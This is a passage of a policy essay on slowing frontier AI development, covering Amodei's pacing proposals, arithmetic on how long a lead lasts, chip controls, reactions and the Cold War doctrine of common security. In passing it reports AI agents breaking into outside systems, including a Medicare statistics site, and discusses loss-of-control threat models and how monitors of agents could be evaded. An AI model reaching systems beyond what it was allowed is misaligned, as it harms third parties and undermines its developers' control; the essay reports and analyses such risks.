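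2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Competition law makes some of this difficult, so Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

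The plan therefore committed Anthropic to letting outsiders watch it, but not to slowing down by any stated amount.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

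### What the November essay added

In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes federal legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, submit the model to mandatory outside testing, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company planned to use it only internally.

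A further proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. Another would have the government stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

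Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period on its own and delayed a pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much difference such measures would make, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
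|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Single six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Although they are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low, the estimates suggest that a delay to one stage of the work can look much larger than it is.

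### How much time a lead buys

Suppose two countries are advancing at the same speed and the leader is L months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction s of its former speed while the rival keeps going. The gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the lead lasts L / (1 − s) months. At full speed, the leader would have made the same progress in s × L / (1 − s) months. The difference, L months, is the extra time gained for safety.

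If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half its former speed while its rival moves at that former speed, the lead lasts 12 months. The leader makes six months' progress in that time, so slowing down gives it six extra months to do the same work. Any other reduced speed also gives it six extra months by the time the lead runs out.

| Leader's speed | Lead lasts | Progress, in months at full speed | Extra time |
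|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete stop) | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 6 | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 24 months | 18 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 60 months | 54 | 6 months |

A leader can use up its lead only once, so timing matters. If it slows down too early, it uses the time studying models from which it can learn little, but if it waits too long, it may already have lost control.

The leader gains more time if the rival also slows. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed and the rival slows to a larger fraction r, the lead lasts L / (r − s) months and the extra time is L × (1 − s) / (r − s). For example, if the leader moves at half speed and the rival at three-quarters, a six-month lead lasts 24 months and gives the leader 12 extra months. If both move at half speed, the lead never runs out.

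Copying can either shorten or extend the time a leader gains by slowing down. A spy who steals a finished model could wipe out the lead overnight. But a rival that depends on imitating the leader's advances will slow down when the leader does. If half of the rival's progress comes from imitation and the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to three-quarters speed, and the leader gains 12 months instead of six.

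### How large the American lead is

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei accepts in his September essay that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead. A six-month lead would therefore gain six months, which is too little by itself because he wants a year or two. To gain 18 months from that lead while moving at half speed, the United States would need China to slow to two-thirds of its present speed.

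Parrack argues that the more important advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI systems do more of the research, having more chips is in effect having more researchers. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this could make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American laboratory could then cut its research speed by almost half and still keep pace.

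If that is right, the United States could slow down considerably without losing any of its lead. But Abiri's figures show that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed despite a similar American advantage in computing power. The advantage may well matter more once AI does most of the research, but a government would take a considerable risk by relying on that before seeing it happen.

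Bauschard also asks what it means to lead "in AI." One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots and uses AI in more factories. A few months' lead on a benchmark matters to security only if it changes what one side can do to the other. A government that set its pace by a single measure could therefore be too cautious in some areas and too confident in others.

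### Chip controls and the H200

Export controls are meant to slow the rival without its consent. In the example, controls that slowed China by a quarter would double the time the United States could gain, from six months to 12 months.

American policy has recently moved the other way. After Trump's H200 decision in December 2025, the Commerce Department issued rules in January 2026 that allowed Nvidia to sell the chips to China case by case. The chips had to pass independent testing in the United States, and shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. China was slow to accept the chips, partly because the government wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. Customs officials reportedly turned shipments away at first, before the government approved some purchases.

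Amodei wants much stricter controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei endorsed three bills in November. As introduced, the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

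Amodei also wants China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst whom Stan quotes, objects that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's help, yet calls for restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Controls and an agreement would both slow China down, but the controls may make the agreement less likely.

A defender can reply that China has more reason to bargain if it does not expect to win, and that export controls give Washington something to trade. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal relies on the first argument. The second is harder to use, because a leader that depends on chip controls for its lead would lose some of that lead by lifting them. Amodei's November essay calls for negotiating with China while "holding the line on export controls," so he does not offer to trade them.

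Even an equal slowdown would prolong America's lead. If both countries drop to half speed, China will need 12 months instead of six to reach the point where America is now. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. But America and the Soviet Union agreed to their first such cap in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal, whereas China would be agreeing to stay behind.

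### How people reacted in September

The industry's response was unusually friendly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Google leaders agreed within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Semafor had reported in February that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared Amodei's doubt that any company could slow down without help from regulators. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that in July 1,134 people at AI laboratories had already urged the government, in a letter, to create ways of controlling how fast AI advances.

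Trump replied the next day. He allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen." He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

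The frame did badly in this hard test. Amodei had accepted that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, asked for tougher chip controls and limited the slowdown to what the lead allowed. The heads of the companies that were supposed to win the race agreed with him, but the president still treated slowing down as a way to lose.

China's government was no more receptive. Its commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony," although Stan points out that the essay was one executive's blog post, not American policy. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the state-run newspaper Global Times, concluded that the real motive was to maintain market dominance. One analyst said the leading companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The newspaper pointed out that Anthropic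 was preparing to go public and had signed large contracts for computing power, including a $45 billion agreement with the cloud company Nscale.

Some Americans made the same charge, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Nobody can settle what Amodei's motives were, but the contracts show that Anthropic expected to keep growing quickly. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks before the essay appeared.

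Other critics accept the danger but do not want the companies to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

### The antitrust suit and what companies did next

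On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

Several companies publicly calling for the same thing is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a secret deal would be, but the suit points to a real obstacle. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, and a mutual slowdown would be such an agreement. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. That is true of steps such as admitting evaluators, but not of a joint limit on speed, because each company wants to know that the others will keep to it.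 A law that binds every company would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

By early December, evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, and the company had announced its waiting period and the delay to pretraining. OpenAI had paused training, cancelled a release over safety concerns and put off its plan to go public that year. Much of this was a response to accidents. Parrack notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, which had broken into systems including a non-public Medicare statistics site in Australia. Of these measures, only Anthropic's two-week wait limits how soon a company can use a new model to build the next one.

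### Whether slowing hands China the lead

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify these models. Leavy writes that Amodei's plan would hurt America on both counts. It would slow the race to superintelligence, and its safeguards assume that an owner can withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

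In reply to the first worry, Parrack argues that pacing may not slow development much overall, because accidents, failed training runs and cancelled releases have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Parrack also argues that America's lead is not safe at full speed either, because China could steal the models, and that a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security.

The second reply is better. Careful work may prevent some setbacks, but a company that expected caution to make it faster would be careful without a law. Security is different because a theft could destroy the whole lead, so taking a few months to prevent one could be well worth it.

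Parrack also argues that the United States could run far more AI systems than China even if their models were equally good. Suppose the United States had nine units of computing power and China had one. If China put half a unit into research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers and defences, 17 times China's 0.5.

The three remaining risks Parrack considers are that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. The last is especially awkward politically because nobody can observe the lead directly, and an impressive Chinese model could appear at any time. DeepSeek's R1 prompted calls for deregulation even though it did not put China ahead. A president who had slowed American companies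 down would have a much harder time explaining such a surprise.

Leavy's point about open-weight models is harder to answer. A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would not affect most open ones, so America could still compete with Qwen in many markets. But if America's best models were also the ones that needed a way to be withdrawn, it could not release them as open weights.

### Whether a few months are enough

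Lifland criticizes the plan from the opposite side. The AI Futures Project thinks nobody is close to knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. It expects the necessary work to take many years, much longer than the American lead. To gain five extra years from a six-month lead while moving at half speed, the United States would need China to slow to 55 percent of its present speed, so the extra time would depend almost entirely on the agreement and very little on the lead.

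The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan, but he would try it first.

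Amodei rejects a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin says many people in the industry think someone will eventually build whatever is possible, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical. This belief can be self-fulfilling, as in the assurance game.

The choice depends mainly on how long the safety work will take. If it takes another year, the United States might be able to complete it using its lead, better security and some help from chip controls. If it takes ten, only an agreement with China would allow enough time, and using up the lead first could waste the best opportunity to get one. Amodei has not shown that a year or two would be enough, and the AI Futures Project cannot show that China would respond to a pause by slowing down.

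### Whether seeking a lead provokes a race

A lead large enough to allow a slowdown may also frighten a rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes nuclear conflict and loss of control more likely. They also argue that the prize may be smaller than advocates of racing think, because even a clear winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk. They are criticizing racing rather than slowing down while ahead, but a strategy that begins by building up a lead and denying chips to the other side must still do much of what they warn against.

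Amodei sees a large American lead as a cushion, but Bauschard argues that Chinese leaders might see it as a reason to act while they still can. A 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a move against it would also threaten the computing power on which the lead depends.

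Amodei could answer that the rivalry already exists, and that a leader moving at half speed is less alarming than one at full speed. Bauschard himself accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. This answer would be more convincing if China could see the slowdown as easily as it can see the chip restrictions. Anthropic's evaluators might eventually provide evidence that one company is keeping its word, but Chinese officials would need to trust those evaluators, and would also want to know what other companies and any secret government project are doing.

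## Common security and shared threats

Common security is the doctrine that rivals can be safe only together, because each depends on the other's survival and restraint. A government that accepts this doctrine wants its rival to be careful and unafraid, even if the rival is far behind. This differs from slowing down while keeping a lead, which still relies on being stronger than the rival.

### The Palme Commission

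The doctrine takes its name from *Common Security*, the 1982 report of the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which was chaired by Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden. The commission's members came from both Cold War alliances, neutral countries and the developing world, and served as individuals. They included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for studying the United States.

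In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, Palme (1982) told the UN General Assembly that nobody could win a nuclear war. He argued that nobody could count on keeping one limited either, because leaders would have to stay rational and command systems would have to keep working amid unprecedented destruction. Building more weapons did not help, he said, since a country that did so still could not stop an attack. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concludes that a country cannot make itself safe in the long run just by deciding what forces to deploy, because its safety also depends on how its adversaries react.

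The commission's principles, as listed in the International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* (2022), were:

- Every nation has a legitimate right to security.
- Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between states.
- Countries should show restraint in their policies.
- Military superiority cannot bring security.
- Common security requires cuts in weapons and limits on their quality.
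- Governments should not tie disarmament talks to other political events.

Palme added that the two sides should aim for parity instead of superiority, and that only negotiation could establish what parity meant. He opposed tying talks to other events because negotiators need continuity, and because arms limits are not a reward for an adversary's good behaviour. SALT II had recently suffered from being tied to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

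### How it differs from deterrence and alliances

Under deterrence, a state stays safe because its rival fears retaliation. The commission thought nobody could make this arrangement foolproof, and wanted peace to rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than a threat of mutual destruction." It did not expect governments to give up deterrence immediately. It proposed steps for the next two to five years, such as a ban on nuclear tests.

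Common security has to include the adversary, whereas an alliance excludes it by definition because the members promise to help one another against an attacker. The two ideas can coexist, and the Palme Commission also wanted the UN to send observers and troops to prevent border wars in the developing world, which Palme called a first step towards collective security.

Ashton Carter and William Perry, both later American defence secretaries, and John Steinbruner proposed a more practical variant in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (1992). Governments agree in advance to limit the forces they build, so that each can defend its own territory but none can assemble the means for a large attack. Carter and his co-authors compared this to preventive medicine, and collective security to emergency treatment. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had already applied the principle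 by limiting each of the two blocs to 20,000 tanks.

| Doctrine | What keeps a country safe | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The rival fears retaliation | Threats against a rival's AI projects |
| Alliance | Partners will help against an attacker | Democracies that share technology and restrict chip exports |
| Common security | The rival feels safe and takes care | Joint restraint and shared safety research |
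| Cooperative security | Agreed limits leave nobody able to attack successfully | Agreed ceilings on computing power or capability |

### Gorbachev and the missiles in Europe

Common security became Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who told a Communist Party congress in February 1986 that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest test of what the idea achieved.

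In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach all of Western Europe, and from 1983 NATO deployed American missiles in response. President Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides scrap all such weapons, but the Soviet leaders of the time refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also limit American missile defences, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let in the other's inspectors.

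Advocates of common security give the idea much of the credit. Sundström and Lindh, in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security*, describe it as the guiding concept of the later disarmament talks. According to the International Peace Bureau, a federation of peace groups, Arbatov's memoirs show that the commission's discussions transformed his view of the world and that he then influenced Gorbachev. A memoir is weak evidence of its author's influence, but scholars have made a similar case. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1994 that Gorbachev's new thinking owed much to contacts between Soviet researchers, Western European social democrats and American arms-control experts.

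In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (winter 2000–01), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on economic weakness. The Soviet economy was falling behind, the armed forces consumed a large share of it, and the country was missing out on technology that Western firms were developing across borders. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a leader in that position had to retreat, and that the new ideas appealed because they justified doing so.

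Soviet weakness helps explain the timing of the missile agreement but not its terms. Gorbachev's predecessors also faced slow growth, yet they walked out of the missile talks in 1983. The missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, so scrapping them saved little money. A weak state might also have clung to its advantage in numbers and kept foreign inspectors out. Common security gave Gorbachev a reason to do the opposite, because if American fear endangered the Soviet Union, giving up more missiles than the other side was not a defeat. NATO's deployment also mattered, because he could get NATO's missiles removed in return.

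The INF Treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it is in decline, so neither has Gorbachev's economic motive for seeking a way out of an arms race. But the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union and both Reagan's and Gorbachev's time in office. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Loss of control as a shared danger

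Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds a superintelligent system, fails to control it, and the system spreads across the internet. Americans would be in danger even if their own laboratories had built nothing like it. Chinese citizens would be in the same danger if an American laboratory made the mistake. An official who believes this has a selfish reason to want the other country's laboratories to be good at safety. In the worked example, this official thinks q1, the chance of disaster when only one side races, is high.

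Accidents in 2026 showed, on a small scale, how harm can spread beyond a developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Humans regained control each time, so these accidents do not show that a permanent loss of control is likely.

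In one respect, the case for common security is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The main nuclear danger came from two arsenals aimed at each other. A developer could lose control of superintelligence with no enemy involved, so defeating a rival would not remove the danger. Threats would also do little to prevent it, because a developer already has reason to fear losing control. The developer needs to know how to keep control, and a rival can help with that.

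The case is weaker in another respect. The Palme Commission visited Hiroshima and heard from survivors, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so people who warn about it have to rely on theory and on the misbehaviour of less capable AI systems.

### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways:

- The country that starts the race might lose it.
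- The race could lead to war. To save time, nuclear powers might let AI decide whether to launch their weapons, and a weaker power that was losing ground would be especially tempted. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Hidden cyberattacks could also leave a government unaware that an enemy had already compromised its forces, so that both sides entered a war expecting to win.
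- Humans could lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It also draws people and money away from that work and encourages secrecy.

These dangers do not all justify the same policy. Someone who fears losing to a rival may race harder, while someone who fears war may want hotlines, or a lead so large that nobody would dare to attack. Only the danger of losing control of AI gives a country a reason to want its rival's AI research to succeed at least in part, so the case for common security depends mainly on that danger.

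Rendall and colleagues concede that such a loss is not certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more, but an AI that seeks power may still fail to get it.

The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, which scholars call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But one developer can also make all five safer by finding out how to align such systems and telling the others.

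### Giving safety research to a rival

Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to collaborate on safety research, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an early step. They think this collaboration could succeed even if attempts to limit capability fail. A country could also do the research alone and give away the results.

Suppose two countries each have a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI, and either failure would ruin both. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. One country then invents a technique that halves a country's chance of losing control. The total risk falls to 14.5 percent if the inventor keeps it to itself, and to 9.75 percent if it shares the technique. If the disaster is a loss of 20, as in the worked example, sharing reduces the inventor's expected loss by 0.95. The inventor should share if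 it would lose less than that from the technique also improving the rival's capabilities.

The rival might also use its new confidence to take more risks. If it builds a more powerful system and its own risk climbs back to 10 percent, the total returns to 14.5 percent. The inventor has then gained no safety and faces a stronger competitor.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War precedent of the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

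The precedent is encouraging because a lock does not make a bomb more destructive, but it can make a bomb easier to deploy. The United States first fitted such locks to weapons in allied countries, where it worried about who might seize them, and a government that trusts its locks is freer to spread its weapons more widely. Trust between the two governments also matters. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had decided not to give Pakistan this technology, citing legal restrictions, and that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a secret "kill switch." A Chinese laboratory could have the same worry about American safety software.

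AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from AI capabilities than a warhead's lock is from the warhead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They intended it partly as safety research. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and a commercial race followed.

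Some kinds of safety work carry much less of this risk than others. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with the easiest to share.

| What a country shares | How it helps the rival to be safe | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and safety procedures | Both sides understand a warning in the same way | Very little |
| Tools for checking compliance | Each side can tell whether the other keeps an agreement | Ways to defeat the tools |
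| Accident reports | Developers can avoid repeating a mistake | Weaknesses in the reporting side's own systems |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers learn sooner what a model can do | Hazardous test questions about weapons |
| Methods for monitoring AI agents | Developers catch agents that break rules | Ways to evade the monitors, and the confidence to use more agents |
| Training methods that improve obedience | Developers keep better control | A more useful model, including for an army |

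*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly identifies ways of verifying agreements and shared protocols as suitable areas for rivals to work on together.

Researchers already publish a lot of alignment work, and Chinese laboratories can read it. It is harder to decide whether to share the techniques that companies keep secret, which may become the most valuable as models improve. When a technique is safe enough to release, publishing it is probably easier to defend in Washington than giving it directly to Beijing, and it does nearly as much good.

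### Who talks about shared threats

Scientists have gone furthest with this frame. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants recalled that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. These red lines limit AI itself as well as how people use it, but the participants cannot bind their governments to them.

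Chinese policy scholars tend to be more cautious. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, at Tsinghua University, writes that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, and that talk of a race makes this more likely by deepening mistrust. Xiao proposes modest remedies, including exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI accidents, and work on a common vocabulary.

Xiao wants to separate the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities. The separation works for risks such as a misread malfunction, but not if greater capability is itself the source of the danger. Xiao uses the language of shared threats mainly to support the policies of managed competition.

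The Chinese government uses similar language for a wider purpose. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Roytburg reports that 29 countries joined, none of them a major Western democracy, and that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate.

### The Security Council in September 2026

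All these uses of the frame came up together at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi held talks in Washington. France had convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose.

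Sam Altman said that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before and should do so again. Roytburg reports that Altman also said OpenAI had slowed its development in the past and would do so again. Dario Amodei repeated his proposal to start with narrow bans and work up to harder agreements, and asked for a global system for reporting incidents.

The governments were further apart. The United States rejected international controls, while China's representative, Fu Cong, accused major powers of using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). According to Xinhua, Fu called AI the common wealth of humanity and asked countries to avoid an arms race in military AI, leave the final decision to humans and encourage open-source development. He also wanted better regulation and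 emergency cooperation to deal with risks that arise from AI itself. Xinhua's account contains no call to slow AI development.

Fu was talking mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, whereas Bengio was talking about a shared danger. These concerns can conflict. If the worst danger is losing control of powerful systems, it makes little sense to encourage every developer to release models that nobody can withdraw.

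### Whose interests the language serves

Each of these positions suits the people who hold it. China leads in open-weight models and wants Washington to loosen its chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of Xi's main requests at the summit. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the Council that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by Edemilson Paraná, makes a careful case for dialogue, but it appeared in Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, and treats American restrictions as the start of a cycle to which China responds.

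On the American side, suspicion of regulatory capture extends to the testing and verification that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic recommended to the Council. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a greater risk than powerful AI. Hugging Face distributes open models and so has an interest in this argument, but Delangue also reported that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

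Self-interest does not make an argument false, and common security is itself an appeal to self-interest. A better test of a government's sincerity is whether it will give something up for the principle. Gorbachev gave up about a thousand more missiles than Reagan did and let American inspectors into Soviet bases. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet made a comparable concession on AI. Beijing gives up little by founding an organisation or warning about human control, and Washington could publish government-funded safety research without weakening its position much.

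### Whether a shared threat brings cooperation

Common security requires the American and Chinese governments to believe in the danger from AI, and Trump has dismissed warnings of it. Each government must also believe that its own laboratories could cause a disaster. American officials who think that only careless Chinese developers would lose control of AI have a reason to build advanced AI first, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about American developers.

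Even sincere fear of a shared threat may not produce restraint, because officials may fear falling behind a rival more. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red."

Leaders can change their minds, however. When the Palme Commission began work in 1980, the superpowers had stopped negotiating. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," which was close to the commission's conclusion. That took five years and a new Soviet leader, and there may be less time to reach agreement on AI. Sharing safety research can start sooner because it does not need the other government's agreement, and a Chinese engineer may adopt an American technique simply because it works.

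Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that a common danger will unite rivals. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026) examines the failed attempt to "macrosecuritise" nuclear weapons, which means getting people to treat them as a threat to all humanity that justifies exceptional measures. Many leaders understood the danger in the 1940s, but they did not agree on international control, and the Baruch Plan failed. Governments then built their defences around the bomb, which made it much harder to give up.

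Success can also lead to complacency. Rendall and colleagues argue that because deterrence has not failed so far, states behave as if it never will. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, most years would pass without one, but the chance of at least one in a century would be 63 percent. They fear that companies and governments will make a similar mistake with AI by taking early success at alignment as proof that the problem is solved. Each new model that caused no disaster would then make restraint seem less necessary, even if the models were becoming more dangerous.

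The historical failure was only partial. Rivals who could not agree to abolish nuclear weapons still limited tests, slowed the spread of the bomb and scrapped the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. Governments also acted on a shared threat in 1987, when they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they gave up little because substitutes were becoming available. Restraint in AI would mean giving up far more, although less general systems might provide some of the same benefits. Superintelligence is easier to negotiate over than the bomb in one respect, because no army or economy depends on it yet. That advantage will disappear if governments wait until someone has built it.

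### Restraint that does not depend on a lead

Common security could justify a mutual slowdown that continues for as long as the danger does. A country that slows down only because it is ahead has to speed up again when its rival catches up. But if any uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, it does not matter who is ahead, and the same reasoning could justify a ban on building one. It could also justify helping a rival's laboratories become safer, which is hard to defend in an arms-race frame, where a rival's failures count as gains.

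Advocates of restraint can use the common-security frame to answer the charge that restraint lets the rival win, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Under this frame, a sudden advance by the rival is a reason to negotiate faster. But the argument persuades only people who already believe there is a real danger of losing control of AI. If they stop believing that, or decide that their own side has solved alignment, the old reasons for racing return.

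Parity would be the hardest principle for Washington to accept. Under the INF Treaty, the side with more missiles gave up more. The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, so equal ceilings could require it to make most of the cuts. Amodei's plan avoids this by letting the United States keep its lead. A president who took common security seriously would have to explain why the country should give up some of that lead.

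## AI as a long economic contest

Some scholars compare AI to electricity rather than to a missile, which gives its owner an advantage as soon as it works. Electricity made countries richer over several decades, as people rebuilt factories around it, and no country won a race to have it. In this frame, countries gain power by spreading AI through their economies, and the contest has no fixed end. A lead in AI therefore seems worth less to these scholars than it would in an arms race, so giving up part of it would be easier.

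### How general-purpose technologies shift power

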